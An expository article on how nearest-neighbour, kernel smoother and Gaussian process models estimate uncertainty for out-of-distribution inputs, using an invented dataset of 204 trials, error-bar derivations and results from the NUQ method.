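# Uncertainty estimates for out-of-distribution inputs in nearest-neighbour and kernel models

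## What do nearest-neighbour and kernel models predict, and what can they be uncertain about?

Nearest-neighbour and kernel models store past examples and compare each new input with them. If similar inputs led to a certain outcome before, the model predicts that outcome again. Because each prediction is based on identifiable examples, the amount of similar data can also indicate how much to trust the prediction. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use this idea to compute an uncertainty estimate, a number that estimates how far a prediction may be wrong.

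Uncertainty estimates matter most for out-of-distribution inputs, which come from regions where the training distribution (the process that generated the stored examples) put little or no probability. A model's predictions for these inputs have the same format as any others, and the prediction alone doesn't show that the nearest example was far away.

### Two ways of averaging stored outcomes

Suppose the store holds $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with an outcome $y_i$. The k-nearest-neighbour method, which Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed in 1951, finds the $k$ stored inputs closest to the new input $x$ and averages their outcomes:

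$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} y_i$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of those $k$ neighbours. A small $k$ lets the prediction follow local detail but also random noise, while a large $k$ gives a steadier average but includes examples from farther away. The choice of $k$ does not always have to be precise. When Seppäläinen, Kubečka and colleagues (2025) predicted the binding energies of clusters of sulphuric acid and water in *Fast and Interpretable Machine Learning Modelling of Atmospheric Molecular Clusters*, any $k$ between about 5 and 15 worked similarly well once they had learned a suitable distance from the data.

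The kernel smoother, which Èlizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson proposed in 1964, averages over all the stored examples and gives the closer ones more weight:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x - x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x - x_i)}$$

The kernel $K_h$ gives the similarity of two inputs, which usually falls with their distance. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $K_h(u) = \exp(-u^2/2h^2)$, which equals 1 at distance zero, about 0.61 at distance $h$ and about 0.01 at distance $3h$. The bandwidth $h$ is the distance over which the smoother treats inputs as similar. The denominator, the sum of all the kernel weights at $x$, is called the kernel count. It stands in for the number of samples at $x$. An example at exactly $x$ adds 1 to it, and a distant example adds almost nothing.

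When the outcomes are 0 or 1, both averages estimate a probability. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, 2022) uses the kernel smoother this way to estimate the probability of each label at a given input.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, specified by a mean and a kernel. It also predicts from similarities, because its kernel determines how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. Its best guess is again built from a weighted sum of stored outcomes, and it gives a variance with each prediction.

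### A dataset of 204 trials

A small invented dataset shows how these predictors behave. Someone has tried an action 204 times, each time recording one number that describes the conditions (the input) and whether the action failed (outcome 1) or succeeded (outcome 0). They spread 200 of the trials evenly over inputs from 0 to 1, and two of these failed, one near 1/3 and one near 2/3. The other four trials were all at input 2, and all succeeded. What chance of failure should a model predict at inputs 0.5, 2 and 3?

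| | Input 0.5 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest trial | 0.0025 | 0 | 1 |
| Kernel count (Gaussian, bandwidth 0.1) | about 50 | 4 | about 8 × 10⁻²² |
| Failure rate from the kernel smoother | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Failure rate from the 10 nearest neighbours | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Failure rate from the 100 nearest neighbours | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Each predictor gives the same answer at 3 as at 2. The two points have the same nearest neighbours, and the plain average does not depend on how far away those neighbours are. The kernel smoother gives the trials at 2 a minute weight when the query is at 3, but it then divides by the sum of the weights so that they total one. The four successes at 2 therefore determine almost all of the prediction. The distance and the kernel count distinguish 3 from 2, but neither predictor includes them in its output.

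The spread of the neighbours' outcomes does not restore it. Seppäläinen and colleagues point out that a nearest-neighbour model suits this kind of uncertainty estimate, since a variance or a set of quantiles is as easy to compute from the neighbours as their mean. They concede that the estimate is inaccurate when there are few neighbours. In the table's example with ten neighbours, the spread is zero at all three inputs because all ten outcomes agree at each one.

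### Known and unknown coins

Suppose thousands of tosses have shown that one coin is fair, and another coin has never been tossed. A forecaster who knows nothing else will give heads a probability of 1/2 for both. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show why a single probability does not distinguish the two cases. The predicted probability is the average of $\alpha$, the coin's true chance of heads, over all the values the forecaster considers possible. That average is 1/2 if $\alpha$ is certainly 1/2, and also if every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

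The fair coin leaves only aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself and would remain however much data we collected. The untested coin adds epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks slowly with more data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the rate as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ tosses, so if the coin is in fact fair, the typical error in the estimated chance of heads is 0.25 after 4 tosses, 0.05 after 100 and 0.005 after 10,000.

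*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x)$, the variance of the outcome at a fixed input, and all other uncertainty as epistemic. For an action that fails with probability $p$, this variance is $p(1-p)$. If the true failure rate at $x = 0.5$ is 1%, the aleatoric uncertainty there is 0.0099. Another thousand trials would improve the estimate of the failure rate but would not change this variance.

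A straight-line model can be wrong because the true relationship is not a straight line. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that nearest-neighbour methods assume so little about the shape of the relationship that this source of epistemic uncertainty almost disappears. The remaining epistemic uncertainty comes from a shortage of data and tends to be high where data are sparse. This is the main reason for hoping that a count of nearby examples could measure epistemic uncertainty in these models.

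The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the coins suggest, because it depends on what the data record, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman also stress. Suppose the two failures between 0 and 1 happened on the two coldest days. They look like chance when only the input is recorded, but may turn out to be predictable once temperature is added as a second input. The same 204 trials would then be spread more thinly, over a two-dimensional space. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls the usual discussion incoherent because researchers have used the word "epistemic" for several distinct quantities, including densities, measures of information and variances. It also objects to the common statement that only epistemic uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In this dataset, for example, nobody knows the failure rate at 3. If it is 50%, the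 aleatoric variance there is 0.25, about 25 times its value at 0.5.

### When the inputs change and the relation does not

A query at 3 can arise because people use a model under conditions they did not sample. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between training and use, but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Zamolodtchikov and Hang (2024), in *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift*, write the unchanged relation as $P_{Y|X} = Q_{Y|X}$, where $P$ is the distribution that produced the training data and $Q$ is the one the model meets in use. Their example is a vision system trained on daytime photographs and used on night-time ones.

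According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work on out-of-distribution detection concerns semantic shift, where new kinds of outcome appear. For example, if a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane, none of the answers it can give is correct. By contrast, the trials have only two possible outcomes at every input, so a correct failure rate exists at 3 as well.

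Kotelevskii and colleagues distinguish the best possible rule for predicting outcomes from a model's estimate of that rule. The best rule depends only on the relation between input and outcome, so it remains the best after a covariate shift. The estimate, however, "might be arbitrarily bad" in areas with few or no training examples. In the dataset, for example, the action might fail 1% of the time at every input, or it might fail 1% of the time up to input 2 and then increasingly often, reaching 90% at input 3. Both possibilities assign exactly the same probability to the 204 recorded outcomes, so no analysis of those outcomes can tell them apart. Ten thousand more trials between 0 and 1 would not help. Zamolodtchikov and Hang state the general result that if the training inputs and the inputs in use come from regions that do not overlap, the prediction error stays above some constant however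 large the training set is.

When the training inputs only partly overlap with the inputs seen in use, the damage depends on how thinly the training data cover the query. *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (2024) analyses the kernel smoother by comparing how many times more often an input occurs in use than in training with $nh^d$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $h$ the bandwidth and $d$ the number of input dimensions. $nh^d$ is roughly the number of examples within one bandwidth in a region of ordinary density. The smoother becomes unreliable where the ratio is much larger than $nh^d$, because it averages nearby examples and there are few of them. A model with a fixed formula, such as a straight line, may suffer less, since examples from everywhere help to fit it. That advantage depends on how accurate the formula is. For example, a line through the 204 trials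 would run on past 3 near zero in both of the imagined worlds.

Held-out tests give little warning of the problem if the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data. Seppäläinen and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour model on 13,000 molecular structures and found that the quantiles of the neighbour sets matched the true values well for 3,471 unseen structures from the same collection. When they instead kept the largest clusters out of training and tested on those, the mean error of their best nearest-neighbour model rose from about 1 to 1.63 kilocalories per mole. This increase is moderate, which shows that errors far from the training data are not always severe, but the ordinary test could not have shown how large it would be. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) cites earlier work showing that ordinary cross-validation, which scores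 a model on held-out parts of its own training data, can be biased under covariate shift.

### Flagging, bounding and estimating failure

People want an uncertainty score for at least three tasks. They may want to flag unfamiliar inputs, perhaps to pass them to a human. They may want to bound a prediction's error, so that they can say the true failure rate is within a given number of percentage points of the estimate. Or they may want the probability that an action will fail, so that they can decide whether to take it. A score that flags unfamiliar inputs perfectly can still be useless for the other two tasks.

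Suppose we flag every input whose distance to the nearest trial exceeds 0.5. This rule flags 3 and passes 0.5 and 2, which is a sensible way to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but it does not bound the error. At 2 the distance is zero, yet an action that fails 20% of the time would succeed four times in a row with probability $0.8^4$, about 41%, so the estimate of 0% could easily be 20 points too low. At 3 the distance is 1 in both imagined worlds, but the estimate of 0% is off by one point in the first and by 90 in the second. The kernel count is more informative at 2, where it drops to 4 from about 50, but turning a count into a bound requires further assumptions about the noise and about how fast the failure rate can change.

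Neither score gives the probability of failure. If every other one of the 200 trials between 0 and 1 failed, the failure rate at 0.5 would rise from 1% to 50%, but all the distances and kernel counts would stay the same because they depend only on the inputs.

A good bound on the error would not settle the matter either. In the altered dataset, the error bar at input 0.5 is fairly narrow and sits around 50%, so the estimate is fairly precise even though the action fails about half the time. At input 2, both versions of the dataset allow a range of failure rates, and choosing one requires an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. If all rates from 0 to 1 were equally plausible, the probability of failure on the next trial after $f$ failures in $m$ trials is $(f+1)/(m+2)$. This gives 1/6 at input 2 if only the four trials there count. At input 3, where no trials count, it gives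 1/2, the same as for the untested coin. Someone with reason to expect failure rates near 1% everywhere would estimate about 1% at both inputs.

Kotelevskii and colleagues split the chance that a classifier is wrong at $x$ into an aleatoric part, the chance that even the best rule is wrong there, and an epistemic part, the classifier's excess over that chance. A purely epistemic score leaves out the aleatoric part. For example, a classifier that predicts success at every input is wrong 1% of the time at 0.5 if the true failure rate there is 1%. The best rule is also wrong 1% of the time, so the excess is zero. At 3, in the world where the action fails 90% of the time, the classifier is wrong 90% of the time. The best rule would predict failure and be wrong 10% of the time, so the excess is 80 percentage points. An ideal epistemic score would equal that excess and leave out the 10. For the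 alternating failures at 0.5, it would be zero, because no rule does better than a coin toss there.

The same confusion of tasks occurs with neural networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier's uncertainty about the label is a poor sign of unfamiliarity, since a familiar image can be ambiguous and an unfamiliar one can receive a confident label. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that flagging unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute for catching errors. In one of its examples, an image classifier labels 93.7% of its ordinary test images correctly, but only 80.4% when their brightness is doubled and 37.9% when it is quadrupled. A monitor that counted the images at double brightness as out-of-distribution and detected every one would discard about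 four correct answers for each wrong one, and would still let through the errors on 6.3% of the ordinary images.

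## How does the amount of nearby data become an error bar?

To turn a count of nearby examples into an error bar, we split the error of a local average into two parts. The first comes from randomness in the neighbours' outcomes and shrinks as we average more neighbours. The second arises because the neighbours are not exactly at the query point, and it can grow with their distance from it. To estimate the size of the error, we need to know how noisy the outcomes are and how fast the true function can change.

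### The error of an average over k neighbours

Write each stored outcome as $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$. Here $f$ is the true function (for the trials, the true failure rate), and the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent random errors with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The average over the $k$ nearest neighbours then misses the truth by

$$\hat f(x) - f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} \varepsilon_i \;+\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} \big(f(x_i) - f(x)\big)$$

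The variances of independent errors add, so the first sum has variance $ks^2$, and dividing it by $k$ gives an average error with variance $s^2/k$. The typical size of that average is therefore $s/\sqrt{k}$, which is the noise term. For 0-or-1 outcomes, the variance $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4, so $s$ is at most 1/2 even if the failure rate $p$ is unknown.

The second sum contains no randomness in the outcomes and would remain if we repeated every trial a million times at the same inputs. To bound it we need a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how fast $f$ can change per unit of distance, so that $|f(a) - f(b)| \le L\,|a-b|$. If all $k$ neighbours lie within distance $r$, each difference in the sum is at most $Lr$, and so is their average. This is the bias term. The error is then about

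$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}} + L\,r$$

A larger $k$ shrinks the noise term but increases $r$, because the average includes points farther from the input. The table shows this at input 0.5 in the dataset of 204 trials, with $s = 1/2$ and two possible values of $L$. With $L = 0.1$, the failure rate can change by at most ten percentage points per unit of distance.

| Neighbours $k$ | Radius $r$ | Noise term (points) | Total if $L = 0.1$ (points) | Total if $L = 1$ (points) |
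|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0225 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 18.1 |
| 22 | 0.0525 | 10.7 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| 100 | 0.2475 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 29.8 |
| 200 | 0.4975 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 53.3 |

The best $k$ is about 100 if the failure rate changes slowly and about 22 if it can change ten times as fast. The best $k$ also depends on the query. At input 2, the four trials there have radius 0 and a noise term of 25 points. The fifth neighbour is a unit away, so with $L = 1$ it is best to stop at four. With $L = 0.1$, averaging the 60 nearest trials lowers the total to about 19 points, even though 56 of them are more than a unit away.

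Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proves a bound of this form that holds, with high probability, for all query points and all sufficiently large $k$ at once. He also gives a rule for choosing $k$ separately at each query, which increases $k$ until the squared distance to the $k$-th neighbour exceeds a guess at the noise that shrinks as $1/k$. The rule does not require knowing $L$. Choosing $k$ for each query by cross-validation would be difficult, because Kpotufe knows of no reliable proxy for the error at a single point. Reeve, Mellor and Brown (2018), in *The k-Nearest Neighbour UCB Algorithm for Multi-Armed Bandits with Covariates*, build a bandit algorithm on the same two terms and choose the $k$ that minimises their sum.

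The noise term is a typical size, and the actual error will often exceed it. *Generalization Bounds for Contextual Stochastic Optimization using Kernel Regression* (Wang, Hanasusanto and Ho, 2024) derives a guarantee for a smoother that averages all examples within distance $h$ equally and ignores the rest. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which the noise in an average of $m$ outcomes between 0 and 1 exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. For 95% confidence, this gives a noise term of 14 points with 100 trials and 68 points with four. By this method, the four successes at input 2 therefore rule out only very high failure rates.

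### The kernel count takes the place of k

The same argument works for the kernel smoother, with unequal weights. If example $i$ has kernel weight $w_i$ at the query, the noise has variance

$$s^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2} \;\le\; \frac{s^2}{C}, \qquad C = \sum_i w_i$$

The inequality holds because a weight between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so $\sum w_i^2$ is at most $C$. The noise term is therefore at most $s/\sqrt{C}$, which is the nearest-neighbour formula with the kernel count in place of $k$.

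With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.25, the kernel count is about 120 at input 0.5 and 4 at input 2. With the earlier bandwidth of 0.1, the counts were 50 and 4. The wider kernel takes in more trials around 0.5, but there are almost no others around 2 to include. With $s = 1/2$ and the wider kernel, the bound on the noise term is 4.6 points at 0.5 and 25 points at 2. The exact variance formula gives 3.9 and 25 points.

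In the bias term, the weighted average distance to the examples replaces the radius. This distance is 0.18 at input 0.5 and about 0.001 at input 2, so with $L = 0.1$ the bias is at most 1.8 points at 0.5 and negligible at 2. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) proves a similar bound for 0-or-1 outcomes. The bound adds a term for the function's curvature and uses 1/2 as the outcomes' largest possible standard deviation.

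In the middle of evenly spread data, the bias is often smaller than the Lipschitz bound. If the failure rate rises steadily, neighbours on one side have rates that are too low and those on the other side have rates that are too high, so the errors cancel. The remaining bias depends on curvature and shrinks with $h^2$ instead of $h$. The errors do not cancel at the edge of the data or beyond it, where all the neighbours lie on the same side.

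At input 3 the two variance formulas give very different results. Each of the four trials at 2 has a kernel weight of about 0.0003 there, so the kernel count $C$ is 0.0013 and $s/\sqrt{C}$ is about 14, although the error cannot exceed 1. The exact variance is the same as at 2, because the smoother still averages the same four outcomes equally. The main risk at 3 is bias, since all four trials are a full unit away. A tiny kernel count is therefore a good reason to distrust the prediction, but it does not measure the prediction's error.

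Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2021), in *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the kernel count as a proxy for the number of visits to a situation. They add a constant $\beta > 0$ to it, which prevents division by zero, so that $C = \beta + \sum w_i$. Up to constants and logarithms, their error bar for a reward between 0 and 1 is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{C}} + \frac{\beta}{C} + \text{constant} \times h$$

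The outer terms account for noise and bias. The middle term accounts for dividing by the enlarged count, which pulls the estimate towards zero by at most $\beta/C$. Where there are no data, $C$ equals $\beta$, so the middle term is 1 and the error bar covers every possible reward.

### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

The bias term is only as reliable as the value chosen for $L$. At input 3, $L = 0.1$ gives a bias of at most 10 percentage points. But in the imagined world where the failure rate climbs from 1% to 90% between inputs 2 and 3, $L$ must be at least 0.89, so choosing $L = 0.1$ rules that world out by assumption.

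More data of the same kind would not settle the choice. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that the Lipschitz constant is the steepest rate of change anywhere in the input space, so samples cannot give an upper bound on it unless they cover every input. They can give a lower confidence bound, because if the averages at two sampled points clearly differ, the function must be at least that steep somewhere between them. The paper proves that this lower bound converges to the true constant and suggests using the bound as an estimate. This is reasonable if sampling eventually reaches the whole space, but the trials contain no information about the slope between 2 and 3.

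*Smooth Sailing* (2025), which uses Lipschitz bounds to extend conclusions from sampled locations to others, concludes that domain knowledge must guide the choice of $L$. In its method, choosing a very large $L$ to be safe widens the bias bound but lowers the noise estimate, because a rougher function can account for more of the variation in the outcomes.

### Counts and distances as estimates of density

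The distance to the $k$-th neighbour and the kernel count both estimate the density $p(x)$ of the training inputs, meaning the probability per unit of length, area or volume around $x$. If a ball of radius $r$ around the query contains $k$ of the $n$ examples, the density there is roughly the fraction $k/n$ divided by the ball's volume. In one dimension the ball is an interval of length $2r$, so

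$$\hat p(x) = \frac{k}{2rn}$$

For a Gaussian kernel, the corresponding estimate is the kernel count divided by $nh\sqrt{2\pi}$, where $h\sqrt{2\pi}$ is the area under the kernel.

In the dataset, the true density between 0 and 1 is 200/204, or 0.98. At input 0.5, the ten-neighbour estimate is 1.09 and the kernel estimate with bandwidth 0.25 is 0.94, which is slightly low because the kernel extends below 0 and above 1. At input 2, the estimates are 0.024 and 0.031. The estimated density is therefore about 45 times higher at 0.5 than at 2 with the neighbour method, and about 30 times higher with the kernel method. With $k = 4$, the neighbour estimate at 2 would be infinite because the radius would be zero.

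The noise term can therefore be written with a density in place of a count. The number of examples within reach is proportional to $n h^d p(x)$ in $d$ dimensions, so the noise variance is proportional to $\sigma^2(x)/(n h^d p(x))$, where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the outcome variance at $x$. If we also adapt the bandwidth to the query, the ratio $\sigma^2(x)/(n\,p(x))$ governs noise and bias together. *The augmented van Trees inequality* (2026) gives a large-sample bound on the kernel smoother's mean squared error which, for a Lipschitz function, is proportional to

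$$\left(\frac{L^{d}\,\sigma^2}{n\,p(x)}\right)^{2/(2+d)}$$

With ten times as many samples, this bound falls by a factor of 4.6 in one dimension but only 1.5 in ten dimensions.

### Why extra dimensions empty the neighbourhood

The exponent is unfavourable because volume grows quickly with dimension, and a fixed number of examples leaves most of it empty. Suppose we spread 200 examples evenly over a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and make a query at its centre. To contain 10 of them, a smaller cube around the query must fill 5% of the volume, so its sides have length $0.05^{1/d}$.

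| Input dimensions | Side of the cube that holds 10 of 200 trials | Trials needed to reduce that side to 0.05 | Kernel count at the centre (200 trials, bandwidth 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 200 | 120 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 4,000 | 72 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 32 million | 15 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 100 trillion | 1.2 |

In ten dimensions, the nearest ten trials come from a region that spans three quarters of the range of every input, so the bias term can be large even at the centre of the data. A low kernel count also no longer reliably indicates an unusual query. This query is as typical of the training data as any input could be, yet its count is lower than the 4 at the thinly sampled input 2 in the original dataset. A wider bandwidth restores the count but also increases the bias.

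Wang and colleagues find that the number of samples sufficient for an error of $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions grows as $1/\varepsilon^{d+2}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Because of this curse of dimension, halving the error takes 8 times as many samples in one dimension and 4,096 times as many in ten. Kpotufe proves that no other method can improve on this rate in general if all we know is that the function is Lipschitz.

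Real data often vary in far fewer dimensions than the number of recorded features. If a machine has two controls, records that each contain a hundred measurements of it may all lie near a two-dimensional surface. Kpotufe shows that the error of k-nearest-neighbour regression depends on this intrinsic dimension near the query, and that the method benefits from a low dimension even when the user doesn't know it. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) obtains the same advantage for data on a smooth curved surface.

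These results provide little assurance for out-of-distribution inputs. Kpotufe's bound requires the probability in a ball around the query to shrink no faster than a power of the ball's radius. At input 3, a ball of radius 1.5 contains data but one of radius 0.75 contains none, so the condition fails. Wang and colleagues assume that the density stays above some positive number wherever inputs can occur, which excludes out-of-distribution inputs.

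### Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification

Kotelevskii and colleagues turned the density form of the noise term into an uncertainty score for neural-network classifiers, in a method called Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification (NUQ). Without retraining the network, NUQ takes its embedding (feature vector) of each input and applies a kernel smoother to the embeddings of the training examples.

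With two classes, the method starts from the smoother's estimate $\hat\eta(x)$ of the probability $\eta(x)$ that the label is 1. The best possible rule is wrong with probability $\min\{\eta(x), 1-\eta(x)\}$. The classifier does worse only if $\eta(x)$ and $\hat\eta(x)$ fall on opposite sides of 1/2. Its excess error is then $2\,|\eta(x) - 1/2|$, which cannot exceed $2\,|\hat\eta(x) - \eta(x)|$ because 1/2 lies between $\eta(x)$ and $\hat\eta(x)$.

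The next step is to estimate how far $\hat\eta$ is likely to be from $\eta$. For a large training set of $N$ examples and a suitable bandwidth, the difference is approximately normal with mean zero and variance

$$\tau^2(x) = \frac{\tilde C}{N}\,\frac{\sigma^2(x)}{p(x)}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = \eta(x)\,\big(1-\eta(x)\big)$$

where $\tilde C$ depends only on the kernel and its bandwidth. The average absolute value of such a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\tau$, or about $0.8\,\tau$. This gives the two parts of the score:

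$$U_a(x) = \min\{\hat\eta(x),\, 1-\hat\eta(x)\}, \qquad U_e(x) = 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\hat\tau(x)$$

$U_a$ is the aleatoric part, $U_e$ is the epistemic part, and their sum is the total uncertainty. With more than two classes, the method estimates a probability for each class and uses the largest class variance for $\hat\tau$.

Summing over the whole training set for every query would be slow, and distant examples have almost no weight, so NUQ uses a fast approximate search to find a limited number of nearest neighbours and sums over those alone. On a sample of 75,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 20 neighbours were enough for nearly the best results. Kotelevskii and colleagues chose the bandwidth that classified the training data most accurately in cross-validation, and assumed it would also suit out-of-distribution inputs.

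For the trials at input 0.5, with bandwidth 0.25 and the inputs themselves as features, the smoother estimates a failure rate of 1.3%. The aleatoric part is then 1.3 points and the epistemic part 1.4. The normal approximation has mean zero, so it leaves out the bias term. Its average estimation error is 0.7 points, but the bias could be as large as 1.8 points if $L = 0.1$. Leaving out the bias is justified only if the bandwidth is so small that noise outweighs bias, and cross-validating for accuracy does not ensure a bandwidth that small.

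The score also relies on an estimate of $\sigma^2(x)$, which is nearly zero at input 2 because no failure was recorded there. *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing* (Noskov, Fishkov and Panov, 2023) later addressed the unreliability of variance estimates far from the training data. In its setting, a model may decline to predict a numerical outcome whose variance is too high. The test accepts a prediction only if the estimated variance is below the limit by a margin that grows as the density falls. Below a certain density, it rejects the prediction whatever the variance estimate. For a one-dimensional Gaussian kernel and a 5% significance level, this cutoff is a kernel count of about 3.8. Input 3 would fall clearly below it and input 2 just above, although the test's constants assume normally distributed outcomes and the outcomes here are 0 or 1.

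### How NUQ performed in 2022

The main experiments tested whether the epistemic score could separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Kotelevskii and colleagues trained ResNet-50 image classifiers, which were standard at the time, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They measured the separation by ROC-AUC, the percentage of pairs in which a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing would give a ROC-AUC of 50.

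| Training data | Unfamiliar images | NUQ | DDU | Ensemble of five networks | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 89.7 | 89.6 | 82.9 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 92.3 | 92.1 | 86.5 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Synthetic images (Smooth) | 96.8 | 97.1 | 83.7 | 76.6 |
| ImageNet | Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 99.5 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 80.4 |
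| ImageNet | Unknown classes (ImageNet-O) | 82.4 | 74.1 | 51.9 | 28.2 |

DDU, the closest competitor on CIFAR-100, fits a single Gaussian to the embeddings of each class and uses the resulting density as its score. NUQ tied with DDU there using the same kind of density model, so the tie isn't evidence for local counts. With a Gaussian-kernel density on the same features, NUQ's scores dropped to 84.4, 88.2 and 85.5. On ImageNet the kernel density worked better, and NUQ outperformed every other method in the comparison. Kotelevskii and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet embeddings have a more irregular shape, which one Gaussian per class fits poorly.

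Fitting NUQ took 28 minutes on ImageNet, compared with 49 hours to train the network, and it added 9% to prediction time. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as long to train and to make predictions. On text classification with little training data, NUQ mostly matched or beat the other methods that add little computation, though one of them did better on one of the out-of-distribution tests.

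ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every error bar by ten would leave the table unchanged. The results therefore support NUQ as a way to flag unfamiliar images but do not show that its error bars have the right width. An experiment with 5,000 artificial points came closer to testing this, because the true label probabilities were known. The epistemic score followed the smoother's actual error well, but the data were one-dimensional, which makes neighbours easy to find.

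## How does a Gaussian process measure uncertainty, and what do the methods report far from all data?

The error bars so far have needed a count of nearby examples for the noise term and a Lipschitz constant for the bias term. A Gaussian process replaces both with one assumption, its kernel, and computes a single variance that accounts for noise and distance from the data.

The textbook chapter *Regression*, from Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables in which every finite subset has a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the random variables are the function's values at different inputs. The prior mean $m$ is our best guess before seeing any data, and the kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. The chapter's main example is the squared-exponential kernel:

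$$k(x,x') = k_0 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

It has the same shape as the Gaussian kernel of the smoother. The prior variance $k_0$ is our uncertainty about the function's value at any single input before we have data. The length-scale $\ell$ is roughly how far the input has to move before the function's value can change much.

### The posterior mean and variance

After $n$ noisy outcomes, the function's value at a query $x$ still has a Gaussian distribution, with mean and variance

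$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - m)$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

The vector $\mathbf{k}(x)$ holds the kernel values between the query and each stored input, and the matrix $K$ holds those between every pair of stored inputs. The noise variance is $s^2$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The mean starts from the prior mean and moves towards the stored outcomes in $\mathbf{y}$, giving more weight to those whose inputs are similar to the query. The variance starts from the prior variance $k(x,x)$ and subtracts the amount by which the data reduce uncertainty at the query.

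The inverse matrix corrects for redundancy. Two stored inputs that lie close together have a large covariance in $K$, so the second adds little to the first. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) describes how samples provide less information about the function when they are closer together, as measured by the kernel.

The variance does not depend on the observed outcomes, since $\mathbf{y}$ appears only in the formula for the mean. If we keep the kernel and noise level fixed, the posterior variance at 0.5 is therefore the same in the original dataset and in the altered one, where every other trial between 0 and 1 failed. In practice, people often choose the kernel and noise level by fitting the outcomes, so the outcomes affect the variance indirectly.

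### How the variance resembles a count

Suppose all $n$ observations are at the query itself. Their average has noise variance $s^2/n$. To combine it with the prior we add the precisions, which are the reciprocals of the variances:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{k_0} + \frac{n}{s^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{s^2}{n + s^2/k_0}$$

Without the prior, this variance would be $s^2/n$. The prior acts as $s^2/k_0$ extra observations, all equal to the prior mean. It serves the same purpose as the constant $\beta$ that Domingues and colleagues add to their kernel count, because it makes the variance $k_0$ instead of infinity when $n$ is zero.

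For the 204 trials, let the prior mean, the prior standard deviation and the noise level $s$ all be 1/2, so that the prior counts as one extra observation. This model is only an approximation, because the outcomes are 0 or 1 and the prior gives some probability to failure rates below 0 and above 1. With a length-scale of 0.25, only the four successes matter at input 2. The estimated failure rate there is $0.5/5$, or 10%, and the standard deviation is $0.5/\sqrt{5}$, or about 22 percentage points. The smoother's noise term there was 25 points.

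We can also invert the formula to calculate how many direct observations at the query would have produced a given posterior variance $\sigma^2$. The number is $s^2/\sigma^2 - s^2/k_0$.

| | Input 0.5 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, length-scale 0.25 (points) | 7.0 | 22 | 50 |
| Equivalent direct observations | 50 | 4 | 0 |
| Standard deviation, length-scale 1 (points) | 4.2 | 21 | 41 |
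| Equivalent direct observations | 141 | 4.9 | 0.5 |

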